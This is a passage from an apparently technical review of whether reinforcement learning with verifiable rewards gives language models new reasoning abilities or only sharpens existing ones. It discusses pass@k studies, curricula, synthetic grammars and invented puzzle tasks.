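Two later studies found much the same. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, and concludes that RLVR "does not expand" what a model can do. Those percentages would match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the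 pass@64 drop may be a single problem.

### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model will sometimes reach the right answer by bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. A base model's answers usually vary more than a trained model's, so some of its advantage at large k could come from making more different guesses.

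Yue and colleagues checked whether the models were guessing by reading solutions to the hardest problems each had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On grade-school problems, the base model had at least one soundly reasoned solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, after removing problems that the model could guess without reasoning, they found sound solutions for five of the base model's six clear cases and four of the trained model's six. Guessing evidently doesn't explain most of these successes, though the AIME sample is tiny.

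Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, tried to automate the check. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a correct answer only if another language model approves the reasoning, or "chain of thought", that led to it. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the base model caught up under ordinary pass@k, but under the new measure the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every k up to 1,024. The trained model showed no such improvement on Minerva, perhaps because the training had covered only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

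They also offer a theoretical reason why a reward for answers alone should improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to a right answer, β the chance that flawed reasoning does, and s the share of attempts with sound reasoning. In a large group of attempts, the average advantages under GRPO are

sound reasoning: (1 − s)(α − β) / σ
flawed reasoning: −s(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and s = 0.2, these come to 1.46 and −0.36, so training favours sound reasoning without ever inspecting it. This seems right as far as it goes, but making sound reasoning more frequent is still sharpening. If s is zero, there is no sound reasoning to favour.

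CoT-Pass@k depends on a judge that can recognise bad reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested this by inserting errors into 720 correct solutions. The judge that Wen and colleagues had used approved 90% of the untouched solutions and 92% of those with one number changed in the middle. It also approved 71% of solutions with a wrong final answer. Two larger judges caught many more of the wrong answers but were no better at detecting the changed number.

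This weakens the measure but doesn't settle the dispute. A judge that misses one wrong digit in a long solution might still notice when a base model skips the argument altogether. On models from the same Qwen2.5 family, the main judge in the audit rejected more than a third of the solutions with right answers. But Taşaltı and colleagues found that the measure hardly differed from ordinary pass@k on newer models, so it can't show much about them.

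Lucky guesses are much less of a problem in programming, because a random guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing curves in programming as in mathematics, and this result is harder to dismiss than any from the AIME.

### How familiar the solutions were

A model could also solve an old problem by a new method, which pass@k would not register. To look for this, Yue and colleagues measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the base model. They used perplexity:

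PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ log P(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) )

Here x is the problem, y_t is the t-th of the solution's T tokens, and P is the probability the base model gave that token. A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty, and a perplexity of 2 means the tokens were about as hard to predict as coin tosses.

For two AIME problems, Yue and colleagues took 16 solutions each from the base model and the trained model. Under the base model, the trained model's solutions had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own solutions, so they looked like solutions the base model was already likely to produce. The researchers conclude that the trained model's reasoning paths were all present in the base model.

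Two problems are weak evidence for a claim about "all", and an average over tokens can hide an important step. In a 1,000-token solution, one token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4% compared with a token that was certain. That token might be where the solution takes an unusual turn.

*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) gives evidence that the early steps of a solution matter. It tracks how reinforcement learning changed the probability of 1,530 valid continuations of arithmetic problems. Between an early and a late point in training, the probability per token fell by a factor of about 90 before the first arithmetic operator, but only by a factor of about 1.3 in the rest of the continuation. The model had become much less likely to start these continuations, but once given the start, it was almost as likely as before to complete them.

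### What a teacher adds

Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions, produced a different curve. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and the distilled version stayed well above the base model at every k. Since a network of this size can solve more problems than the base model does, its capacity doesn't explain the limit on reinforcement learning.

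In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of the same base model on the same problems, one to imitate written solutions and the other by reinforcement learning. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, the reinforcement learning version solved 40.8% and the imitation version 36.0%. But with 256 attempts, the reinforcement learning version solved 55.1%, compared with 66.9% for the imitation version and 63.2% for the original model.

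The imitator's new successes are not emergent in the sense used here, because somebody demonstrated the solutions. The same is true of what AlphaStar gained from human games.

### The pretrained model as guide and limit

Yue and colleagues attribute the contrast with Go and Atari to two differences, one of which is that a language model has vastly more possible actions. If it learned from scratch, it would almost never produce a correct answer to reward.

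Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) starts from a pretrained model, whose initial probabilities are called its prior. The prior keeps most attempts sensible enough that some succeed. It also confines the search, because attempts that stray far from it are usually nonsense and receive no reward, so training discourages straying further.

This is plausible, but Yue and colleagues did not test it directly. A prior learned from people also can't be the whole explanation, because AlphaGo and AlphaStar started from human games too and still became far stronger than the networks that only imitated people. Both had opponents that improved during training, and AlphaGo had a search that could find moves its network had rated unlikely. The RLVR models in these comparisons had neither.

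### Zero and nearly zero

Wu and colleagues make the idea of a limit more precise. A language model calculates probabilities with a function called softmax, which never gives exactly zero, so a base model can in principle write any text. But many correct solutions are so improbable that no realistic number of attempts would produce them.

They analyse an idealised form of training that raises the reward while keeping the model as close as possible to where it started. If q(y) is the base model's probability for an answer y, and R(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the new probability is

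π(y) = q(y) · e^{βR(y)} / Z

A larger β gives the reward more weight, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the correct answers to a question have a combined probability of 1%, and e^β is 99. Then Z is 1.98, the combined probability rises to 50%, and each correct answer becomes 50 times as likely. A correct answer that started at one in a trillion rises to one in 20 billion, and one that started at zero stays at zero. Since the formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, it never favours a rare method over a common one.

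In this idealised case, pass@k can't fall, because correct answers gain probability on every question. The declines Yue and colleagues measured must come from something the formula leaves out. Real training uses only a small sample of answers, and it adjusts one network for all questions at once, so a change that improves answers to one question can worsen answers to another.

The formula also allows large gains, because a large enough β could make the correct answers to a question common even if they were all extremely rare. In practice, the model has to sample one of them during training first.

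### When every attempt fails

Under GRPO, an answer's advantage is proportional to r_i − mean(r), its reward minus the average for its group. If every attempt at a question fails, both terms are 0, so every advantage is 0 and the question contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when every attempt succeeds.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, calculate how often a group of G independent attempts contains both a success and a failure:

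1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

With 16 attempts, the group size used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, this gives:

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that a group teaches something |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | 99.997% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 15% |

A problem that the model solves once in a million attempts would yield about one useful group in 62,500. The model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, but it may still learn to solve the problem by training on others. Zhao and colleagues found that training on easy problems improved their models' scores on harder ones.

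Rare successes can also disappear during training. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that coverage fell on problems whose correct solutions were unlikely under the base model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise finds that models easily lose the ability to solve problems they could solve only by repeated sampling. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a vicious circle in which a valid method becomes less probable, the model samples it less often, and training therefore has fewer chances to restore it. The paper calls this loss irreversible, which seems too strong because practice on other questions can change the probabilities again.

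Self-play largely avoids this problem. Leaving draws aside, two equal players each win half their games, and a group of attempts is most likely to include both successes and failures when the success rate is 50%. The opponent is a copy of the player, so the two improve together and the rate stays near 50%. A fixed list of mathematics questions doesn't adjust to the model. Some questions are too hard to provide any signal, and others stop providing one once the model has mastered them.

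The advantage depends on the two sides being well matched. In hide-and-seek, the seekers had almost nothing to learn from while the hiders were shut inside forts. Even when a program wins and loses regularly, it learns only to beat opponents like itself, as KataGo showed when it misjudged groups of stones that formed a loop.

### Training for longer

Perhaps most RLVR experiments stop too early. In ProRL, a 2025 project, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for a prolonged period, on logic puzzles as well as mathematics. Like DeepSeek, they replaced the reference copy from time to time, which let the model move further from its starting point. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL reported new patterns of reasoning but also some loss in pass@k.

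ProRL started with a model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so any improvement from ProRL was over a distilled model rather than a base model.

Wu and colleagues, including four of ProRL's authors, retested ProRL with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Of 3,404 questions, the starting model and the later version of ProRL both solved 2,388. ProRL alone solved 48, of which 39 were outside mathematics. The starting model alone solved 175, and neither solved 793.

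The puzzles gave very different results, shown here for the first version of ProRL:

| Puzzle | Attempts | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, hard set | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 1 | 0% | 88% |
| | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Boxnet, a planning puzzle | 1 | 2% | 10% |
| | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Leg counting | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

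In graph colouring, the solver colours points so that no two connected points match. On the 20-point version, ProRL solved every puzzle within eight attempts, while the starting model solved 2% in eight and 90% in 4,096. Whether this counts as a new ability or as sharpening therefore depends on how many attempts are allowed. The starting model remained far behind at the largest number of attempts only on boxnet and one other kind of puzzle.

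Some of the apparent gains on such puzzles can come from formatting. The starting model often wrote correct answers in a format that the checker rejected, whereas ProRL had learned the expected format from training on these puzzles. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and changed the checker to accept more formats before running their comparison.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that coverage may shrink first and expand later. Training initially strengthens the likeliest answers, but once these have little left to gain, further training can strengthen unlikely ones. Wu and colleagues saw no recovery when they followed another model through 300 training steps. On two of six tests, its coverage rose partway through and then fell below its starting level. On a set of olympiad problems, pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 79.7%.

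Three hundred steps may be too few to show whether reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model. Yue and colleagues' longest run also used only about 460,000 sampled answers, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. These experiments are good evidence about the common recipes for small and medium-sized open models, but they don't show what happens with much more training.

### The 2026 curriculum study

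Cai and colleagues set out to supply the missing successes, using five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each of three rounds had the same stages:

1. The model attempted every training problem up to 256 times. This sorted the problems into five levels, from those it solved immediately to those it never solved.
2. A stronger model wrote worked solutions to between 20 and 43 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the trained model could do, and the trained model learned to imitate them.
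3. The model practised with GRPO on a range of problems chosen to include difficult ones but also enough that it could sometimes solve.

Curriculum training raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points across the five models and three mathematics tests, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models failed to solve 538 test problems in 256 attempts each, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. The curriculum-trained models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that the starting models had solved.

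This is a counterexample to the claim that a model can't get past its starting point in training that includes reinforcement learning. The teacher demonstrated how to solve problems at the boundary, so the gain isn't untrained emergence. The demonstrations, between 60 and 103 for each model over the three rounds, covered training problems, not test problems, so the gain probably reflects some generalisation. But the study compares the full method only with ordinary RLVR and the starting models. It doesn't include a version with the teacher but no reinforcement, or with the curriculum but no teacher, so the results don't show which part produced the gain.

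Some of the starting scores also look too low. One of the five models solved only 16.7% of the 2024 AIME problems in 256 attempts, though Wen and colleagues trusted the same model to judge competition mathematics. A tight limit on answer length would explain such a score, and part of the improvement might then come from learning to finish within that limit.

### Possible and practically reachable

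The limit on response length can matter more than training. Taşaltı and colleagues raised one model's limit from about 16,000 tokens to 64,000, and its pass@64 on the 2026 AIME rose from 40.0% to 96.7% without further training. At the lower limit, the model had usually run out of tokens before it could state an answer.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) therefore counts a success as new knowledge only if the original model finished eight attempts at the problem and got all of them wrong. This excludes failures caused by unfinished answers, but by the usual 95% bound, eight failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate as high as 31%. The bound falls to 1.2% for 256 failures and about 0.04% for 8,192. So any claim that the base model can't solve a problem applies only to a certain number of attempts of a certain length.

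Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model is a meaningful question only if the number of attempts is limited. AlphaZero's untrained network gave some probability to every legal move, so with unlimited attempts it could have played every sacrifice that the trained network later played. Training still did far more than sharpen its random play, because it changed those probabilities so much. In the experiments with language models, training has mostly changed the probabilities much less, raising success on problems that the base model could already solve within some hundreds or thousands of attempts.

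Small improvements can still add up to a large practical change. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time without having learned any new steps. Wu and colleagues suggest that something like this may explain the graph-colouring results. This is sharpening in the strict sense, but it makes the model useful to anyone who can run only a hundred attempts.

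Pass@k also does not resolve the training-data objection. It compares a trained model with its base model, whose rare successes might come from memorised solutions or from combining familiar steps in an unfamiliar way. Distinguishing these requires control over the pretraining data, which researchers have achieved with synthetic tasks.

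## Experiments in which the training data are known, 2025–2026

AlphaZero trained without human data, so it certainly did not copy its strategies from people. Researchers can come close to that certainty with a language model by generating all of its training text themselves or by inventing a task that nobody has written about. They can then check whether a behaviour was in the data before reinforcement learning began.

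The experiments differ in how much control researchers have over the training data. In some, researchers train a small model from random weights on generated text alone, so they know everything it was trained on. In others, they give an ordinary pretrained model an invented task. The task is certainly new, but the model may already have related skills that nobody has listed.

### Rewriting strings of letters

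*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) uses an artificial grammar with 20 letters. Each letter has one to three replacement strings, and no two replacements are the same. An expansion replaces a letter with one of its strings, and a contraction reverses this. For example, under the rule b → sqjg, b expands to sqjg and sqjg contracts to b.

They pretrained a small model from scratch on text that consisted only of such steps. A program generated chains with no goal by starting with a random word and applying 5 to 50 expansions or contractions, writing down the result after each one.

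Abdulsalam and colleagues then trained the model by reinforcement learning with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The program expanded a single letter several times, and the model had to contract the resulting word back to that letter. An answer earned 1 if it was in the right format, each line started from the word that the previous line had produced, and it ended with the right letter. Otherwise it earned 0. The reward did not depend on whether the steps obeyed the grammar.

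The model could write at most 256 tokens. At difficulty 1, a solution made of single contractions fits within this limit. At difficulty 2, such a solution exceeds it by one contraction, at difficulty 3 by two, and so on up to difficulty 5. Training used only difficulties 1 to 3.

In one example, the program turns b into bbimrgdg. The relevant contractions are imr to q, gd to j, bb to s and sqjg to b. Suppose, for simplicity, that the limit is three steps.

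| Step | One contraction at a time | With a merged step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bbimrgdg → bbqgdg | bbimrgdg → bbqgdg |
| 2 | bbqgdg → bbqjg | bbqgdg → bbqjg |
| 3 | bbqjg → sqjg | bbqjg → b |
| 4 | sqjg → b | |

The solution on the left is one step too long. The one on the right fits because its last step skips sqjg. Abdulsalam and colleagues call this a "macro", a step that combines several successive contractions. A "parallel" contraction performs several independent contractions in one step, such as replacing imrgd with qj. Both follow from the rules, but neither appears in the pretraining data, because the program applied only one rule per line. A rewrite that doesn't follow from the rules is "spurious".

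### Shortcuts that were not in the data

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved few of the harder problems even with 1,024 attempts at each:

| Difficulty | Solved within 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 16 |
| 2 | 3 of 16 |
| 3 | 1 of 16 |
| 4 | 0 of 16 |
| 5 | 0 of 16 |

After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts. The pretrained model had failed all of its roughly 33,000 attempts at those levels, so its average success rate there was very probably below 0.01%.

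The shortcuts came late. Early successes were mostly single contractions, which became more reliable first. Macros began to spread around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single contractions by about iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions followed. By the end of training, most of the macros the model used had already appeared at earlier checkpoints, so it had built up a repertoire and was not relying on a new lucky guess each time.

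These shortcuts are emergent by the definition used here, because no example demonstrated them and a program can compute the reward without detecting them. They were not very surprising, however, because the designers had created a need for them by setting the token limit, much as OpenAI's locking rule made ramps useful in hide-and-seek.

Abdulsalam and colleagues write in one place that the model is given only the expanded word, and in another that it is also given the target letter. If it is given the target, it could earn the reward by jumping there in a single step, and the audit would count that jump as a valid macro. The heavy reuse of earlier macros suggests that the model did not do this, since a jump from a whole word would rarely be useful twice.

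A sceptic could also say that the data contained almost everything needed. A pretraining chain that passes through bbqjg, sqjg and b already shows where a macro starts and ends, and the model only has to leave out the middle line. Abdulsalam and colleagues tested how much such chains matter by varying ρ, the weight the generator gave to contractions. If three expansions and one contraction are possible, the chance of a contraction is 1/4 with ρ = 1 and 4/7 with ρ = 4. A higher ρ produces more contractions and more runs of consecutive contractions.

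Models pretrained with a low ρ never reliably developed macros. The researchers then made a data set with about as many contractions as ρ = 2 produces, but fewer in succession. The model trained on it did little better than one trained with ρ = 1. So the model needed to have seen contractions follow one another for reinforcement learning to find a way to merge them, although it never needed to see them merged. This result is more precise than any from searches of web text.

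### Why imitating successes did worse

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, in which the model attempts the same problems, a program discards the failures, and the model learns to imitate its own successes. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but levelled off, and GRPO overtook it. The gap was largest on the hardest problems.

The imitating model produced many steps that weren't single contractions, but most were invalid. The reward doesn't depend on whether the steps follow the rules, so an answer with an invalid step can still end on the right letter, and the model then learns to imitate that step along with the valid ones.

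GRPO also learns from failures. Take a group of G attempts at one problem, of which n succeed. If some type of step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures, the pressure on it is proportional to

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and a spurious step appears in one success and in both failures. The fraction of successes containing the step minus the fraction of failures containing it is 1/2 − 2/2 = −0.5, so GRPO makes the step less common. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the two successes, half of which contain the step, and trains the model to keep using it. For a macro that appears in both successes and neither failure, the difference is 1.

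The formula leaves out clipping and the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so it gives only the direction in which training pushes the model. With unlimited samples and very small updates, the two methods would push the model in the same direction, which is consistent with imitation's strong early results.

### From letters to circuits

The letters in the grammar have no meaning, so a macro could be just a memorised string. To test for this, Abdulsalam and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model about a hundred times larger, and Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false inputs with operations such as AND and OR.

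In one circuit, g₁ is B XOR B and g₂ is A XOR g₁. XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so g₁ is always false and g₂ always equals A. A step-by-step solution computes g₁ and then g₂, while a macro gives A directly.

The researchers replaced the names of the operations with meaningless tokens, so that the model couldn't easily draw on text about them from its earlier training. They taught it what each token did through worked examples that removed one gate at a time, and none of these examples contained the macros they later studied. Then they applied GRPO with a reward for the final answer and a limit of 128 tokens.

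Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit the limit but rarely solved larger ones, even with 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty. All of these solutions used at least one valid macro, and an exact check of every line found no invalid steps.

The variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model could not have memorised the macros as strings. How far it could extend them varied:

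| Simplification | Needed during training | Applied correctly |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) becomes X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) becomes X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) becomes X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X becomes X | No | 0 of 11 |

The third macro is a real but modest extension. Like the first two, it removes a part of the circuit that is always true or always false. The fourth works differently, and the model never used it. It is a standard law in logic textbooks, which Qwen was almost certainly trained on, so the meaningless tokens probably did keep the model from using much of its knowledge of logic, though the evidence for this is a single law.

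### An invented puzzle language

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach, using a pretrained model and a programming language that did not exist when the model was trained. They adapted the language from *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape. One kind of machine removes the first colour and sends the robot in a direction that depends on that colour, and another adds a colour to the end. Solutions to the original game existed online only as images, and the researchers wrote a new text format and new puzzles.

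The main experiment used puzzles such as "accept the robot if its tape contains BRRR", where B is blue and R is red. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, but it solved all of them after the right training.

Sun and colleagues first rewarded only programs that passed every test. No program did, so GRPO had nothing to learn from. They then gave partial credit for the share of tests a program passed. This helped for about 100 steps, but progress stalled with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. A likely reason is that useless programs can earn partial credit. For example, a program that rejects every robot passes all the tests where rejection is correct.

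After a warm-up with partial credit, the researchers switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then jumped to nearly 100%. They call this "grokking", a term for sudden improvement after a long period without visible progress. They saw the same pattern with another kind of *Manufactoria* puzzle and with a 14-billion-parameter model from a different family.

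The warm-up did not help on puzzles that asked for colours to be put at the front of the tape, where the success rate stayed at zero throughout. Practice on other puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if those puzzles were closely related to the target ones. Training on puzzles about repeated colour patterns led to success with BRRR and similar puzzles, while training on equally difficult puzzles about binary numbers did not.

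### How new was the solution?

One failed attempt suggests that the puzzles require reasoning similar to ordinary programming, although Sun and colleagues, who give the example, argue otherwise. In that attempt, made before training, the model wrote that it would build a finite state machine, a textbook device that tracks how much of a pattern it has matched so far. This was the right idea, and the trained model used it too.

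The first attempt failed on two details. It omitted the machine names that the format requires, and it rejected a robot at the first wrong colour. Given the tape RBRRR, it would reject the robot at the first R, even though BRRR comes next. The trained model's program skips the first R and keeps searching.

Judging from this one pair of answers, the jump from 0% to 100% shows that the model learned to carry out a familiar method in an unfamiliar language, not that it invented a method. It had failed to do this in all 128 attempts, so the change is more than sharpening, at least at that number of attempts.

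### Sudden success and rare rewards

A sudden jump looks like a moment of discovery. It can also come from rare rewards alone, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a model uses a successful method with probability p, and a single adjustable number θ controls the choice, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Training that follows the average reward changes p at the rate

dp/dt = η p²(1 − p)²

where η sets the speed of learning. When p is small, halving it makes learning four times slower. For a model that starts at 0.1% and finishes at 90%, the time divides up as follows:

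| Success rate | Share of training time |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 88% |
| 1% to 10% | 9% |
| 10% to 90% | 3% |

A chart of this run would show a line that stays flat for a long time and then rises sharply, although the model had the method from the start and nothing special happened when the line rose. GRPO's scaling of rewards changes the numbers but not the general shape of the curve.

Experiments show the same sensitivity to the starting point. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes attempts to train models to produce a particular quotation. A model that already gave the quotation about 3.5% of the time mastered it after a plateau of 40 steps. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% failed, and a model that never produced it did not learn to. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) finds a similar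 effect in a mathematical model of an agent chasing a moving target. Small differences at the start can lead to exponentially large differences in learning time.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, worked out when such plateaus should appear by analysing a one-layer model that can already perform each step of a task but must learn to chain the steps together. If the training problems increase gradually in length, learning the shorter ones makes slightly longer ones learnable, and progress is steady. If the lengths are far apart, progress stalls after each length and then jumps. Their experiments with multiplication problems of different lengths agreed with this analysis.

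The most direct measurement to help separate the two explanations for Sun and colleagues' jump would be to sample saved copies of the model from the plateau many times each. Each training step produced only 768 answers, so a success rate of 0.1% would average less than one success per step, and a line that stays "below 1%" could hide a tenfold rise. Rare rewards would be enough to explain the jump if the success rate climbed throughout the plateau roughly as the equation predicts, but not if it stayed level for hundreds of steps and then leapt.

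Researchers could also add puzzles of intermediate difficulty, which should shorten the plateau if rare rewards cause it. They could plot the share of tests passed alongside the share of programs that pass every test, to see how much of the jump comes from all-or-nothing scoring. Rylan Schaeffer has given this explanation for sudden jumps in arithmetic.

Even a clear answer would explain only the timing. Rare rewards can delay a new procedure as easily as an old one, so the shape of the curve isn't good evidence for or against novelty. The rewrite grammar gives better evidence, because the researchers could classify each step and see macros replace single contractions.

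### Two conditions for real gains

These successes seem to conflict with Yue and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning rarely solves problems that the base model cannot. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile them. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems, each with a known number of arithmetic operations between 2 and 10.

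They then applied GRPO to problems from different ranges and tested the models with up to 128 attempts per problem. A program compared each solution with the correct chain of calculations and counted an answer only if every step was right, which excludes lucky guesses.

Reinforcement learning made the models more reliable on problems with 2 to 10 operations, but did not increase the share they could solve within 128 attempts (pass@128). On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations worked consistently, and also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved.

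Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning adds real ability only when pretraining has left room for improvement on the task and the training problems lie at the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. By this account, Yue and colleagues saw only sharpening because pretraining had already covered their mathematics and programming problems well. This is plausible, but researchers can't measure how well the web covers olympiad problems the way they can count the operations in generated problems.

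The parts also have to be present in the pretraining data. In another experiment, the models learned to solve problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but their pretraining data included only the simplest, two-operation problems in a second setting. Reinforcement learning could carry the skill over to the second setting, even for the longest problems, when that setting made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when it made up 0.1% or less. Many of the correct solutions to the longer problems had a structure unlike those from the first setting, so the models were not just reusing old solutions with new nouns.

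Zhang and colleagues also tried "mid-training", a stage of ordinary text prediction on problems of 11 to 14 operations before reinforcement learning. With the same amount of computing, this combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Rewarding correct intermediate steps added another 4 to 5% to single-attempt accuracy. Both changes make the result less emergent, because mid-training shows the model solutions and the added reward tells it which steps are correct.

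### Choosing a method and getting better at it

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found no new methods. They used arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers wrap around after 10, and gave the numbers new names in every problem. In "evaluation" problems, the model carries out a list of operations on a known number, while in "inversion" problems it is given the result and has to find the starting number.

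Suppose that, in arithmetic modulo 11, adding 3 and then 1 to an unknown x gives 3. Working forward, the model builds the equation x + 4 = 3 and solves it to get 10. Working backward, it subtracts 1 from 3 to get 2, then subtracts 3 to get −1, which is 10 modulo 11. Either method can solve either type of problem, but forward reasoning is easier for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion.

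The researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct one or both methods on problems with 2 to 5 operations, then applied GRPO to problems with 6 to 9. On these longer problems, single-attempt accuracy changed as follows:

| Methods taught | Type of problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Evaluation | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| Forward | Inversion | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Backward | Evaluation | 11.9% | 11.6% |
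| Backward | Inversion | 38.9% | 96.0% |
| Both | Evaluation | 64.3% | 97.1% |
| Both | Inversion | 27.1% | 94.1% |

The model that could use both methods learned within about 40 steps to use the right one for each problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy selection. Strategy improvement, or getting better at a method the model can already use, took longer and required harder problems than those in the earlier training. The backward-only model improved in this way, from 38.9% to 96.0% on inversion.

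The model that could only reason forward never developed backward reasoning, although that would have solved the problems it was failing. Its accuracy on them was close to the 9% expected from random guessing. Because so few of its answers were correct through sound reasoning, the reward provided little signal for changing its approach. Training also lasted only 500 to 1,000 steps. In the rewrite grammar, macros took thousands of iterations to spread, though the two counts aren't directly comparable.

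### Combining known skills

Combining skills that a model already has falls between choosing an old method and inventing a new one. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of functions that transform strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied two of them in a row. For example, if f reverses a string and g doubles its last letter, g(f(abc)) is cbaa.

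The model learned to handle new pairs of functions and chains of more than two, which it had not seen during reinforcement learning. The ability even carried over to a different task for which it knew the individual skills but had never practised combining them. Training it to predict the next word on the same data had none of these effects. Yuan and colleagues explain in a post about the work that reinforcement learning on single functions had none of them either, so the training problems had to require combining functions.

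*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports the same asymmetry. Practice on combined tasks improved the individual skills, but practice on individual skills helped much less with combined tasks. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the number game Countdown and found that models could reuse parts of solutions in arrangements they had not seen. The models mastered balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before lopsided ones, and still had trouble with those like a − (b × (c + d)), where most of the operations are on the right.

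After Krishnamurthy and colleagues showed their model examples that chained two problems together, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without those examples, reinforcement learning made no progress, even though the model could solve each problem separately. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, likewise found that reinforcement learning on short programs preserved the depth of combination the model had learned by imitation but didn't increase it.

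The difference between Yuan's result and Krishnamurthy's may be due to how many parts the first training problems had. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, the easiest combinations. Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with three to five parts, which a model that had never combined anything would almost never get right. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. On chains of four string functions, reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3%. After a warm-up with examples of combinations had brought the model to about 40%, reinforcement learning raised it to about 50%. Nobody has yet tested the explanation directly by giving Krishnamurthy's model two-part problems during reinforcement learning instead of before it.

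Abdulsalam and colleagues raise another doubt about Yuan's experiment. Its model had already been trained on a large amount of ordinary text, which contains many combined operations, so reinforcement learning may have strengthened a general tendency to combine things. The rewrite grammar experiment avoids this problem because its model had been trained only on data from that grammar.

### How far the results reach

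These experiments support the limited claim that reinforcement learning can combine parts learned in pretraining into procedures that no training example contained. The model must already be able to perform the parts, the problems must require combining them, and some attempts must earn a reward. When no attempt succeeds, partial credit or easier related problems can sometimes provide a reward to learn from.

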